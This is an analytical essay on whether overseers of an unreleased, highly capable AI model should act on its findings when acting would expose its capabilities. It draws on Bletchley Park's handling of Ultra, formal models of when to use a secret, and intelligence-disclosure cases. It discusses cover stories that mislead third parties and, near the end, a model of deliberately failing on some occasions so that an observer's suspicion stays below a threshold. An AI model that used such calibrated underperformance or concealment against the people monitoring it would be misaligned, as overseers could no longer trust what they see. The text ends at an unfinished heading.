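# Whether to Act on a Powerful AI's Advice When Acting Would Reveal What It Can Do

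## The codebreakers' problem and its AI counterpart

People who control a very capable AI system may learn things from it that they cannot act on without revealing how capable it is. For example, a government might learn of a flaw in a rival's software. Acting on that knowledge would benefit the government, but it might also reveal that someone has a machine that can find such flaws. Codebreaking organisations faced a similar choice long before AI, most famously in Britain during the Second World War, and historians have since reconstructed in detail how they handled it.

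In the second week of March 1943, British codebreakers read German messages showing that four merchant ships and a tanker would sail for Tunisia in two convoys on the 12th and 13th. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, had called their cargoes "decisive for the future conduct of operations" in North Africa. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) recounts that British air and naval forces sank the tanker and two of the merchant ships. The planners were supposed to give the enemy another explanation for the attack, such as an aircraft visibly spotting the ships beforehand, but they had carelessly arranged too few of these sightings. On 14 March the codebreakers read another message, which showed that the German air force was suspicious and that somebody there was blaming the loss on a breach of security. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, also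 read it and wrote at once that commanders should not have this intelligence unless it was "used only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged."

The Germans never traced the breach to their cipher, but for the sake of three ships the British had risked a source that was helping them on every other front.

### Ciphers, decrypts and Ultra

A cipher is a procedure for turning readable text into apparent nonsense that only someone with the right key can easily turn back. In the simplest kind, the sender replaces each letter with another according to a fixed list, and the list is the key. German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. An operator typed a letter, an electric current ran through a set of wired wheels, and a different letter lit up. The wheels moved with every keystroke, so the same letter typed twice usually came out as two different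 letters. The receiver needed a matching machine set up the same way. That setup was the key, and the Germans changed it every day.

A decrypt is an enemy message that codebreakers have turned back into readable text without being given the key. The British did this work at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, where the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. These figures come from *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), a talk by a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Ultra was the British name for the intelligence obtained from the more important enemy ciphers, including Enigma.

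Bletchley learned to cope with the daily change of key. At one time the Germans were running about fifty separate Enigma keys for the army, navy, air force, railways and secret service, and at midnight the codebreakers had to start again on each. With the bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for the day's settings, they often had the most urgent keys by breakfast and could then read the rest of that day's messages as they came in. A change to the machine itself was far worse. At the beginning of February 1942 the German submarines switched to an Enigma with four wheels instead of three, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. Hinsley (1992), in an earlier lecture also called *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, describes a huge increase in Allied shipping losses when the submarines returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes that autumn,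 still using the unreadable key. Whatever the German navy's reasons for the new machine, an enemy who knew that Enigma was broken could have deliberately changed the machines everywhere, and Hinsley thought that making the system safe would have been "not easy but not impossible".

So the codebreakers had to look after both the individual decrypt and the ability to produce more, and the decrypt lost its value much faster. Hinsley thought an Enigma decrypt was no use if it came a week late. The ability to read Enigma lasted for years, and Hinsley estimated that Ultra as a whole shortened the war by at least two years and perhaps four. That estimate depends on imagining the war without Ultra, which Hinsley himself called a bold exercise. A commander who held back a decrypt to protect the source therefore usually lost the chance to use it at all.

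Acting on a decrypt could also endanger people far from those who benefited. Because so many keys ran on the same basic machine, if an admiral used a decrypt to sink a convoy in the Mediterranean and the enemy realized its messages were being read, sailors in the Atlantic might have suffered.

### The AI counterpart

In the AI version of the problem, an AI system, called the advisor here, takes the place of the broken cipher. The overseer is the person or body that controls the advisor and decides whether to act on its outputs (findings, forecasts, plans). Exposure happens when others learn, or come to strongly suspect, that the secret capability exists.

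The conditions for this problem already exist, because AI developers use models internally that they have not released to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic had described one such system, "Model 2", in a risk report that August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared stronger than the company's top model, Mythos 5. Staff were using both heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the models carry out on their own, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

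A company can keep a model in-house without keeping it secret. Anthropic itself disclosed that Model 2 exists, and called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them. The insiders who spoke to Mills were worried about safety, and did not describe a plan to conceal what the models could do. Still, the codebreakers' problem depends on a gap between what an organisation can do and what outsiders have seen it do, and that gap exists here.

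Outsiders can glimpse hidden AI capabilities through a system's outputs. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mills cites as a case of hidden power already on public display. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to settle it for more than 150 years. Outsiders could infer from such a proof alone that something unusual had produced it.

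A software flaw reveals less, because people find flaws every day. One more is unremarkable unless it is in code that experts have searched for years, or appears in the same week as a hundred others. A single correct forecast reveals even less, since it could be luck. The less likely a result would have been without a new capability, the more it reveals to an observer. The closest parallel to Bletchley so far is also in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, and that the companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

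This analogy needs testing before anyone relies on it. The claim that using a source reveals it carries over to AI fairly well, but the claim that a source loses its value once others know about it is much shakier. Germany could have made Enigma unreadable by altering it, but learning that an AI system can prove theorems doesn't let a rival stop it from proving them. The rival can still repair the particular flaws the system has found, change the plans it has been predicting, or build a similar system. Whether that amounts to the kind of loss the codebreakers feared depends on the output and on the rival.

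An AI's overseer also may not know the full extent of the capability it is keeping secret, whereas Bletchley knew which keys it could read. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in capability.

### Four options

When acting on a model's useful output would reveal what the model can do, its overseer can act on it openly, act under a cover story, withhold it, or disclose the capability itself. Suppose an unreleased model has found a serious flaw in software that runs hospital equipment, one that no human had noticed in twenty years.

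Acting openly means getting the flaw fixed without trying to manage how that looks. The hospitals get the full benefit immediately. The overseer doesn't have to say where the knowledge came from, but observers will draw their own conclusions. The British came close to this option in March 1943, more through bad planning than by choice.

The overseer can use a cover story, which is a false or incomplete account of how it learned of the flaw. It might credit a human security team or include the repair in a routine update. If people believe the story, the overseer keeps the secret and most of the benefit of acting. But a cover story takes time to arrange, and sometimes no plausible one is available. A story meant to deceive a foreign intelligence service also misleads the software's maker and the hospitals.

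Withholding means doing nothing, or acting on less of the output than one could, in order to avoid exposure. For example, the overseer might fix the flaw only in hospitals that it runs itself, or warn vaguely that the software deserves a review. Withholding protects the secret best, but patients whom a full repair would have protected remain at risk, and they will probably never hear that there was a decision. The overseer can change its mind later because the flaw will still be there next month, when most wartime decrypts would have been useless. However, someone hostile may find the flaw in the meantime.

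The last option is to tell others that the capability exists, whatever the overseer does with the particular output. No codebreaker would have told the enemy, but they could tell a friendly country. Gilbert writes that Churchill agreed in January 1941, when the United States was still neutral, to share information about Enigma with the Americans. An AI overseer can tell a wider circle, because disclosure does not in itself disable the advisor. The overseer also doesn't have to hand the advisor over, as Anthropic showed when it described Model 2 and kept it. Disclosure permanently gives up surprise, but it lets the overseer act on later outputs with much less to hide.

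### Secrecy from whom?

The codebreakers needed to keep their secret from essentially one set of enemies, and they kept it from nearly everyone else because anyone who knew might let it slip. An AI overseer may be hiding a capability from rival states, rival firms, criminals, regulators or the public, and a reason that justifies hiding it from one of these groups may not justify hiding it from another.

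Rival states come closest to the wartime case. A hostile government that learns of the capability can replace its vulnerable systems, speed up its own AI programme, or try to steal the model. If the overseer's advantage depends on the other side not having done these things yet, secrecy has some value, as it did for Ultra. How much depends on whether the two sides are at war and what the overseer intends to do with the advantage.

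Rival firms mainly learn that a capability is possible, but that alone can be valuable. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on the governance of internal deployment (2025), argued that leading AI companies may have strong strategic and economic incentives to use their most advanced systems only inside the company, for as long as those systems are in service. A company using such a system to automate research on the next generation would prefer its competitors not to know how well it was going. This is an ordinary trade secret, and it should count for little against a serious harm that acting would prevent. A more public-spirited argument for secrecy is that news of a leap would drive competitors to rush and skimp on safety. That may well be true in some cases, but the company making the argument also benefits from it, so someone outside the company should check it.

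With criminals, the overseer mostly needs to hide the AI's output. A gang could use a flaw in hospital software to attack hospitals, whereas hearing that an AI can find such flaws would give it only a hint. This secrecy is needed only until the hospitals install the repair, which gives the overseer a reason to hurry.

Regulators differ from other audiences because their job is to check the overseer, which they can't do if the overseer keeps the model's abilities secret from them. An overseer can fairly worry that a regulator will leak or that spies will break into the regulator's files. It may also want secrecy because it fears the regulator will restrict the model, but that fear doesn't justify secrecy. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments generally lack basic visibility into how companies use AI internally. The paper contrasts this with medicines,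 where American companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing.

Some reporting duties now exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as regimes that call for non-public reports to regulators, but finds it still unclear what developers should disclose. It proposes that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. If an overseer can inform a regulator in confidence, the fear that an enemy would find out is a strong argument against publishing but a much weaker one against reporting.

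The public is the hardest case, since nobody can tell the public something without telling all the others too. Secrecy that began as protection against a hostile state can end up sparing a company embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves. A model kept inside the company also misses the outside correction that released systems get. When problems with released systems become visible, companies often respond with improvements, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The public also includes the patients in those hospitals, who cannot object to a decision nobody has told them about.

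## Weighing a gain now against the loss of the secret

The British risked Ultra by attacking the Tunisia convoys. Whether they were right to do so depends on how much the cargoes mattered, how likely the attack was to give Ultra away, and how much Ultra would have been worth if they had let the ships pass. Several political scientists have tried to turn this kind of judgement into a formula.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, argued that cracked codes, double agents and new weapons all raise the same problem of when to use them. A double agent is a spy whom one side has secretly turned against the service that sent them. The controllers can use the agent to tell one big lie, but the enemy will probably stop believing the agent's reports afterwards. If the controllers wait too long for the right moment, the enemy may discover the agent anyway.

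Axelrod illustrated the choice with a gambling game. A player rolls a die and can either take what that roll pays or spend money to wait for a better one. A player who takes any roll wins $7 on average, and one who takes only a three or higher wins $8.25. A player who holds out for a six loses $3 on average, because waiting costs more than the six pays. So the player should settle on the lowest roll worth taking and stick to it.

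Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) adapted the idea to governments that stockpile ways of breaking into computers. Many of these are zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws that its makers don't yet know about. The risk of waiting is that someone will find and repair the flaw before the owner has used the exploit.

### The formula

The model divides time into periods, such as years. In each period the owner has an occasion to use the secret capability, and the stakes are what the owner would gain by using it then. The owner knows the current period's stakes and how often stakes of each size come up, but not when the large ones will come.

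Stealth, S, is the probability that the capability will still be usable next period if the owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the same probability if the owner leaves it alone. P is usually higher than S, but it is still below 1 because a secret source can fail for reasons unrelated to its use. The discount rate, w, converts next year's gains into today's, so with w = 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now. The threshold of stakes, T, is the smallest gain for which the owner is willing to risk exposure.

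Call the chance that the stakes reach the threshold q, and the average gain when they do G. V is what the capability is worth to its owner at the start of a period. With probability q the owner acts, gains G on average, and has a capability that survives with probability S, which is worth wSV today. With probability 1 − q the owner waits, gains nothing this period, and has a capability worth wPV. Therefore

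V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per period while the capability lasts. In the denominator, 1 − wP is the share of the capability's value lost each period even if the owner doesn't use it, and qw(P − S) is the additional share lost through use.

The same reasoning gives a rule for any single occasion. If the stakes today are s, acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the owner should act whenever s is at least w(P − S)V. This threshold is the expected loss from acting, which is the extra risk to the secret multiplied by what the secret will be worth next period.

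Axelrod and Iliev also use a die, but without a penalty for waiting. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. With w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, using the capability halves its chance of lasting another year. An owner who acts only when the stakes are 3 or more acts in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average each time, so V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 5.77. Acting reduces expected future gains by 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so it is worthwhile when the stakes are 3 but not quite at 2.

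Axelrod and Iliev point out that in international affairs the most important events matter far more than the typical ones. They represent this by changing the stakes on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the other numbers unchanged, the best rule is to act when the stakes are 8 or more. The owner then acts half the time and gains about 18.7 on average when acting. V is about 20.3, and the loss from acting rises to about 7.3.

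| Lowest side of the die the owner acts on | Chance of acting, q | V with stakes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | V with stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5.47 | 16.41 |
| Second | 5/6 | 5.75 | 17.82 |
| Third | 2/3 | **5.77** | 19.23 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 5.43 | **20.29** |
| Fifth | 1/3 | 4.58 | 20.00 |
| Sixth | 1/6 | 2.94 | 15.69 |

Setting the threshold slightly wrong loses little value. With evenly spaced stakes, an owner who acts on 2 or more does almost as well as one who waits for a 3, while an owner who waits for a 6 loses half the value. With the doubling stakes, an owner loses roughly a fifth by either always acting or waiting for the 32. Since nobody will know the true numbers precisely, the model is more useful for warning against extreme policies than for finding the exact threshold.

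High persistence favours waiting, because the owner loses little by holding back a secret that will probably still be there next year. Axelrod and Iliev vary persistence while keeping stealth at half of it, using the ordinary die. When persistence is only 0.1, the owner should use the capability on any roll, and when it is 1, the owner should wait for at least a 4. High stealth favours acting sooner. If persistence and stealth are both 0.8, using the capability adds no risk of losing it, so the owner should act every time. A good cover story raises stealth, so the reconnaissance flights that the British staged before attacking convoys made it reasonable to use Ultra for smaller gains.

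Axelrod and Iliev also predict that a busier market in zero-day exploits will make owners use them sooner. When more people search for flaws, someone is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to the intended victim. This lowers persistence, which in turn lowers the threshold. AI systems that search for flaws should have the same effect.

Applying the model to an AI advisor requires deciding which secret its variables describe. An overseer whose unreleased AI has found a flaw in hospital software has two secrets, the flaw and the advisor. An attacker would want to keep the flaw usable, but an overseer who repairs it gives up that secret anyway, so V should stand for the value of keeping the advisor hidden. Suppose this value is 100 units, and one routine-looking repair lowers the chance of keeping the secret for another year from 0.80 to 0.79. The loss from acting is then 0.9 × 0.01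 × 100, or 0.9 units, so even a very valuable secret gives little reason to withhold the repair. The hundredth such repair might look much more suspicious than the first, but the model doesn't account for this because it keeps stealth constant.

An owner who follows Axelrod and Iliev's model may do nothing remarkable for years and then act when the stakes are highest, so they warn that nobody should judge their own vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake. Axelrod had suggested in 1979 that leaders tend to be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A rival government could make the same mistake if it judged an unreleased AI model by its developer's behaviour on ordinary days.

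### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and hindsight

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to several real decisions. The best known is the use of Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran was enriching uranium. The worm made centrifuges speed up in short, damaging bursts while the control panel showed nothing wrong, and it went undetected for 17 months. They describe it as a weapon with low persistence and fairly high stealth that its makers used when the stakes were high. Under their model, the best time to use such a weapon is as soon as possible, and they conclude that this is apparently what happened.

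The weak point is the claim of low persistence, which Axelrod and Iliev infer from the worm's reliance on four zero-day exploits, any of which someone might have discovered. But elsewhere they report that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two popular web browsers over three years, and they take this to mean a persistence close to 1. Even at 5 percent, four independent flaws would all survive a given year about 93 percent of the time. Other software may be different, and Iran might have replaced its equipment, but the paper's own benchmark supports waiting.

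A simpler explanation for the hurry is that delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a nuclear weapon than afterwards. Axelrod and Iliev give this explanation themselves, but their model doesn't include such deadlines, because the stakes come from the same distribution every year.

The attack on Saudi Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is harder still to count as a success for the model. Axelrod and Iliev attribute it to Iran. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. Under the model, attackers with so little stealth should have waited for an important occasion. Axelrod and Iliev reason that Iran's leaders presumably felt they had to show quickly that they were not passive, so the stakes must have been high. The main evidence for this is the attack's apparent haste. If Iran had waited two years, one could have explained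 the delay just as easily by low stakes.

In one of their cases, Axelrod and Iliev think the owner got the timing wrong. In September 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain, China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them this way again. This is the most convincing of the cases, because the evidence for high persistence (years of Chinese dominance) and low stealth (the reaction abroad) doesn't depend on China's decision. But owners' decisions can't test the model if those that fit it count as confirmation and those that don't count as mistakes.

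So the fits are mostly hindsight. The terms help sort out what mattered in a decision, but the fits don't show that anyone could have predicted it. Axelrod presented the 1979 model as advice rather than prediction. In a 2014 video, *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, he described the later paper as an effort to begin "a small step".

### Can an overseer measure any of this?

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, thought history could supply rough figures for stealth and persistence, but the stakes were too vague to be useful. In a polarised political environment, they noted, people treat every situation as high-stakes, which makes the threshold "immeasurable" too. They also objected that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, and that the model counts gains but leaves out losses. Their example of such a loss was the alleged American tapping of German chancellor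 Angela Merkel's phone, which damaged relations between the two countries when Germany found out. They feared that a model without such losses would encourage governments to use cyberweapons "early and often".

Their alternative is to look for the best launch date directly. They multiply the discounted gain at launch by the chance that the weapon lasts until then. For every later period, they add an expected gain if the weapon is still undetected and an expected loss if the target has found it. If gains and losses are constant, the answer is to launch immediately if the total is positive and otherwise never to launch. But holding them constant removes the owner's original reason to wait, which was that the stakes change over time.

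Paulson and Griffin restored some uncertainty by letting the gains vary randomly from step to step. They simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each. When the changes in the gains were small, the best launch date was usually the last one available, but when the changes were ten times as large, it was usually around the first step. However, the simulation picked the best date in each history using the whole history, including what happened after that date. Real owners couldn't do that, so the results don't give them a rule to follow.

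Their new fits to the old cases also have problems. For Stuxnet, they set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which makes the weapon four times as likely to survive a period when used as when left unused. For Saudi Aramco, they calculate how large the gain had to be to justify an immediate attack, then infer from Iran's immediate attack that it must have expected very large or very volatile gains. This reasoning is as circular as the original. Their model also isn't clearly easier to use, because someone still has to put numbers on the gains and losses, and they suggest getting these from rankings or a consensus among the decision-makers.

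They are right about losses, though. Someone using Axelrod and Iliev's formula should add the expected damage from discovery, such as retaliation or a broken friendship, to the loss from acting. The formula also gives one result that needs very little measurement. Since w and P − S can't exceed 1, the loss from acting can't exceed V. Leaving aside that extra damage, the owner should act if acting today would gain more than the secret could bring in all its remaining life, however likely exposure is.

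### When exposure is worth something

In both models, a capability that others have discovered is worthless or harmful to its owner. That fits a zero-day exploit after its victim has repaired the flaw, but an AI advisor can keep working after everyone has heard of it. If a known capability is still worth D, an exposed owner loses only V − D, and the expected loss from acting falls to w(P − S)(V − D). With the ordinary die, setting D at 4 changes the best rule from acting on 3 or more to acting on 2 or more. If D is greater than V, the owner is better off letting others know.

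A known capability can be worth more than a secret one, most obviously because it can deter an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks. The machine works, but it deters nobody because nobody else knows about it. Real governments face a harder problem, because many of their capabilities stop working when the other side understands them. If a government merely announces such a capability, its rival may not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing, but it also helps the rival find a countermeasure.

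Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argued that states sometimes reveal such capabilities, and are more willing to do so when they have, or could build, another way of doing the same job and when they doubt that the adversary can respond effectively. Long told the journal *International Security* (2021) that American planners in the 1960s kept their methods of tracking Soviet missile submarines very secret because they had few other ways of getting such good warning of a major war and thought the Soviets could easily respond. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and moved their submarines nearer home, where they could protect them, and the Americans took years to recover some of their lost ability to track them.

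By the 1980s American planners were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, whatever they learned. Admirals began to tell Congress openly how well the US Navy could find Soviet submarines. According to Long, a former policymaker said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb. Long considers the policy "fairly effective", although it is hard to know how differently the Soviets would have behaved if the Americans had kept this ability secret.

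Green and Long's 2017 essay adds two examples from the same decade. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released radio intercepts to prove that Moscow was lying about it. The Americans had other sources, and changing its communications would have been expensive and bureaucratically difficult for Soviet air defence. The United States allegedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The evidence for this second example is weaker because it comes from East German intelligence.

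An owner can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real and apparently fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thought Green and Long should have distinguished more clearly between what a capability does and how it works, since a navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance without giving away the missile's technical data. A developer could likewise show that its AI model finds serious flaws without explaining how it trained the model. But competitors would still learn that such a model is possible. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, raised the related danger that technology spreads when a state reveals what it has.

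Timing also matters. In a major war, Long expects a government to use what it has. In a crisis, showing a capability may make the other side back down, but unless the government secures a lasting settlement, the rival can repair its weaknesses and return two years later. Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime competition, when it can influence what a rival builds. Axelrod similarly argued in 1979 that important events are rare in peacetime and a secret may well expire before the next one, so an owner who expects a long peace has a reason to reveal the secret to influence the other side's defence investments.

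Some capabilities lose their value as soon as the target suspects that they exist. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) argues that Stuxnet worked partly by making Iran doubt its own engineers. Centrifuges at Natanz were failing perhaps twice as often as normal, and Iranian officials, not knowing why, fired scientists. In the paper's model, hidden sabotage can help persuade a government to abandon a project, but the effect fades as the government comes to expect sabotage and blames it for failures. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing from the sabotage but has to continue, because stopping would encourage the target. A target can adapt in this way without finding the particular flaw.

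### Being believed

A government may also want to reveal what it knows to warn or accuse someone. If it has caught another state breaking an agreement, it can gain by proving it, but the proof may show others how to avoid being caught next time. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma between an incrimination benefit and an adaptation cost. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. This won President Kennedy a great deal of support and embarrassed Moscow, which had promised not to put offensive weapons there. The following year the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

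The natural compromise is to publish the conclusion without the evidence. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because the accusing government nearly always has an interest in the outcome and the missing details are the ones that would have overcome suspicion. Publicity can also do harm when people believe the accusation. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, also by Carnegie and Carson, argues that exposing violations can weaken international rules, because it reveals how common cheating is and makes the cheats look more threatening to their neighbours.

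The United States faced this dilemma in late 2021, when its intelligence agencies concluded that Russia might be about to invade Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes the American response. In early November the CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow and warned President Vladimir Putin that the United States was watching the build-up and that an invasion would have consequences. Later that month Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors. French and German officials doubted that Russia had enough troops in place to occupy Ukraine, and others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff. When the allies asked for more proof, the Americans and British supplied some, but the Americans held back much of the raw intelligence for fear that a leak would expose their sources. The French and German governments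 remained unconvinced.

On 3 December the White House went further and deliberately leaked material to the *Washington Post*, including a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. The material showed that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts with as many as 175,000 troops. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

The disclosures failed to deter Russia. A Ukrainian official quoted in Arab News' *US intel predicted Russia’s invasion plans. Did it matter?* said there had been "zero deterrence". Whether they could have succeeded depends partly on when Putin decided to invade. Burns left Moscow in November believing Putin had already decided, in which case the later disclosures had little chance. But The Intercept (2022) reported an American intelligence assessment that Putin waited until almost the last minute. If that is right, the disclosures had almost three months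 to change his mind and didn't. Either way, telling Russia that others knew its plan did little to worsen the consequences for Russia of carrying it out. Ukraine's government played down the danger in public to avoid economic panic, and the Ukrainian official said mobilising large forces might have given Putin an extra pretext.

The disclosures probably did more to shape how other countries saw the war. In *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, Gurantz (2024) argues that they helped spoil Russia's attempts to stage or invent an excuse for invading, and so helped the United States win support for Ukraine. Gurantz also credits American military restraint and willingness to negotiate, and admits that the effect is hard to measure. After Russia had invaded, President Joe Biden said that the purpose was to leave "no confusion or cover-up" about Russia's actions (quoted in Harrington,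 2022, *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*), but Jones shows that Biden had originally hoped to prevent the war.

According to Jones, even the doubtful allies agreed after a month of briefings to start planning in case the Americans were right, though they still doubted it. Preparing unnecessarily would waste some of their time, but being caught unprepared would be far worse. A warning can therefore be useful to people who don't believe it, as long as the precautions take little time or effort.

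It also helped that outsiders could check some of the claims. Anyone could buy commercial satellite images of the Russian forces, so independent researchers confirmed parts of the American account without seeing any secret source. Outsiders can check some of an AI's outputs in the same way. A software company can test a reported flaw, and mathematicians can check a proof, without knowing what found it. But nobody can test a forecast that a country will invade its neighbour until it is too late, so an overseer who hid the forecast's origin would be asking for a great deal of trust. Even a good source can be wrong about what happens next. The Taipei Times (2026), drawing on more than 100 interviews, reports that the American and British services correctly predicted the invasion of Ukraine but also assumed that Russia would quickly take over the country.

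Jones warns that each declassified report, however carefully edited, reveals to an adversary which person or organisation the Americans have been watching, and so helps the adversary tighten its security. American intercepts picked up Russian officers worrying about how much Washington had revealed, so at least some of the sources seem to have survived in this case. Jones doubts that public disclosure on this scale will become normal.

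*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) suggests a way for a government to persuade others without making its evidence public. The government gives the evidence in confidence to an international organisation that has no strong stake in the dispute. The organisation checks it, keeps the sensitive details secret and announces only its conclusion. Carnegie and Carson tested this idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear activities. They found that when the agency improved its protection of secret intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from the theory, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the agency's security, since many other things affect whether a country pursues nuclear weapons. The arrangement also gives the informed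 government some hidden influence, because it still chooses which secrets to hand over.

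## How repeated success builds suspicion

In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, every use of a secret is equally risky, but real observers remember past events. A German officer could blame one lost convoy on bad luck, but would want a better explanation for ten in a row. Several economists have built models in which suspicion depends on the record so far, and the owner of a secret must decide how often to succeed as well as when.

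### Counting successes

Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, starts from a scene in the film *The Imitation Game*. A fictionalised Alan Turing, the Bletchley codebreaker, promises to work out the fewest actions that would win the war and the most the Germans would tolerate before growing suspicious. Wang tries to calculate that maximum with a model.

In each round, an observer makes a choice and an actor, who secretly knows what it is, pretends to guess it. A right guess earns the actor 1 point, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The observer thinks the actor is really guessing, with a fixed but unknown success rate, and updates an estimate of that rate after every round. Once the estimate exceeds a limit, c, the observer ends the interaction permanently, as Germany would have done by replacing Enigma.

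The observer's prior is what they believe before seeing any evidence. Wang gives it the form of a Beta distribution, which works like a tally with two starting numbers, α and β. The observer begins as if they had already seen α successes and β failures. After x more successes and y more failures, the estimate is

(α + x) / (α + β + x + y)

Suppose α is 1, β is 10 and the limit is 1/4. The estimate starts at 1/11, or about 9 percent. One success raises it to 2/12 and a second to 3/13, or 23 percent. A third in a row would raise it to 4/14, or 29 percent, which is over the limit. The actor can therefore succeed twice safely, and must then either take a third point and lose all later ones or fail on purpose until another success is safe.

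Two failures are enough to make the first success safe, but each further safe success needs three failures before it. The table shows an actor who fails twice and then takes two more successes, the second of which ends the game.

| Round | Actor's guess | Observer's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 2/12 = 16.7% |
| 2 | Right | 3/13 = 23.1% |
| 3 | Deliberately wrong | 3/14 = 21.4% |
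| 4 | Deliberately wrong | 3/15 = 20.0% |
| 5 | Right | 4/16 = 25.0% |
| 6 | Right | 5/17 = 29.4%, and the observer stops |

Whether waiting is better depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value now of a point next round. After two successes, the actor can take 1 point now or wait two rounds for two successes in a row, which are worth δ² + δ³ now. Waiting is better if δ is above about 0.755. Later waits last three rounds, so the two successes that follow are worth δ³ + δ⁴, and waiting is better only if δ is above about 0.819.

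An actor with δ below 0.755 should take the third success at once. An actor with δ above 0.819 should never cross the limit, and will eventually settle into succeeding every fourth round. For δ between these values, the table shows the best sequence. This middle case exists because the first wait is shorter than all the others.

| Strategy | Total value at δ = 0.7 | At δ = 0.8 | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
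| Three successes, then cut off | **2.19** | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Two successes, two failures, two successes, then cut off | 2.11 | **2.54** | 3.15 |
| Never cross the limit | 2.02 | 2.49 | **3.81** |

Patience matters less if the secret may not last anyway. Wang suggests adding a chance that the observer ends the game for unrelated reasons, as when a university makes everyone change passwords without any sign of a break-in. With the earlier figures of 0.9 for the discount rate and 0.8 for persistence, a point next round is worth 0.72 points now, and the actor should take three quick successes. Wang also considers several actors who know of the same flaw. Each then has a reason to act before the others, even if they would all gain by holding back.

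In the basic model, the actor should never fail deliberately when a success would be safe, because swapping that failure with the next success leaves the same tally and earns the point sooner. This depends on every success being worth the same. If the rewards vary, as Wang acknowledges, the actor should sometimes pass up a small one even when taking it would be safe, which brings back the threshold of stakes. The overseer has a limited number of inconspicuous successes and should use them where they do the most good.

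A deliberate failure only helps if the observer sees it. When the British let a convoy through, the Germans could see that it arrived safely. But with software flaws, outsiders see the repairs a developer makes, not the flaws it finds and leaves alone. Withholding a repair therefore avoids another visible success without creating a visible failure. Outsiders would see a failure if, for example, somebody else found a serious flaw in code the developer had already checked.

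### Observers who expect deception

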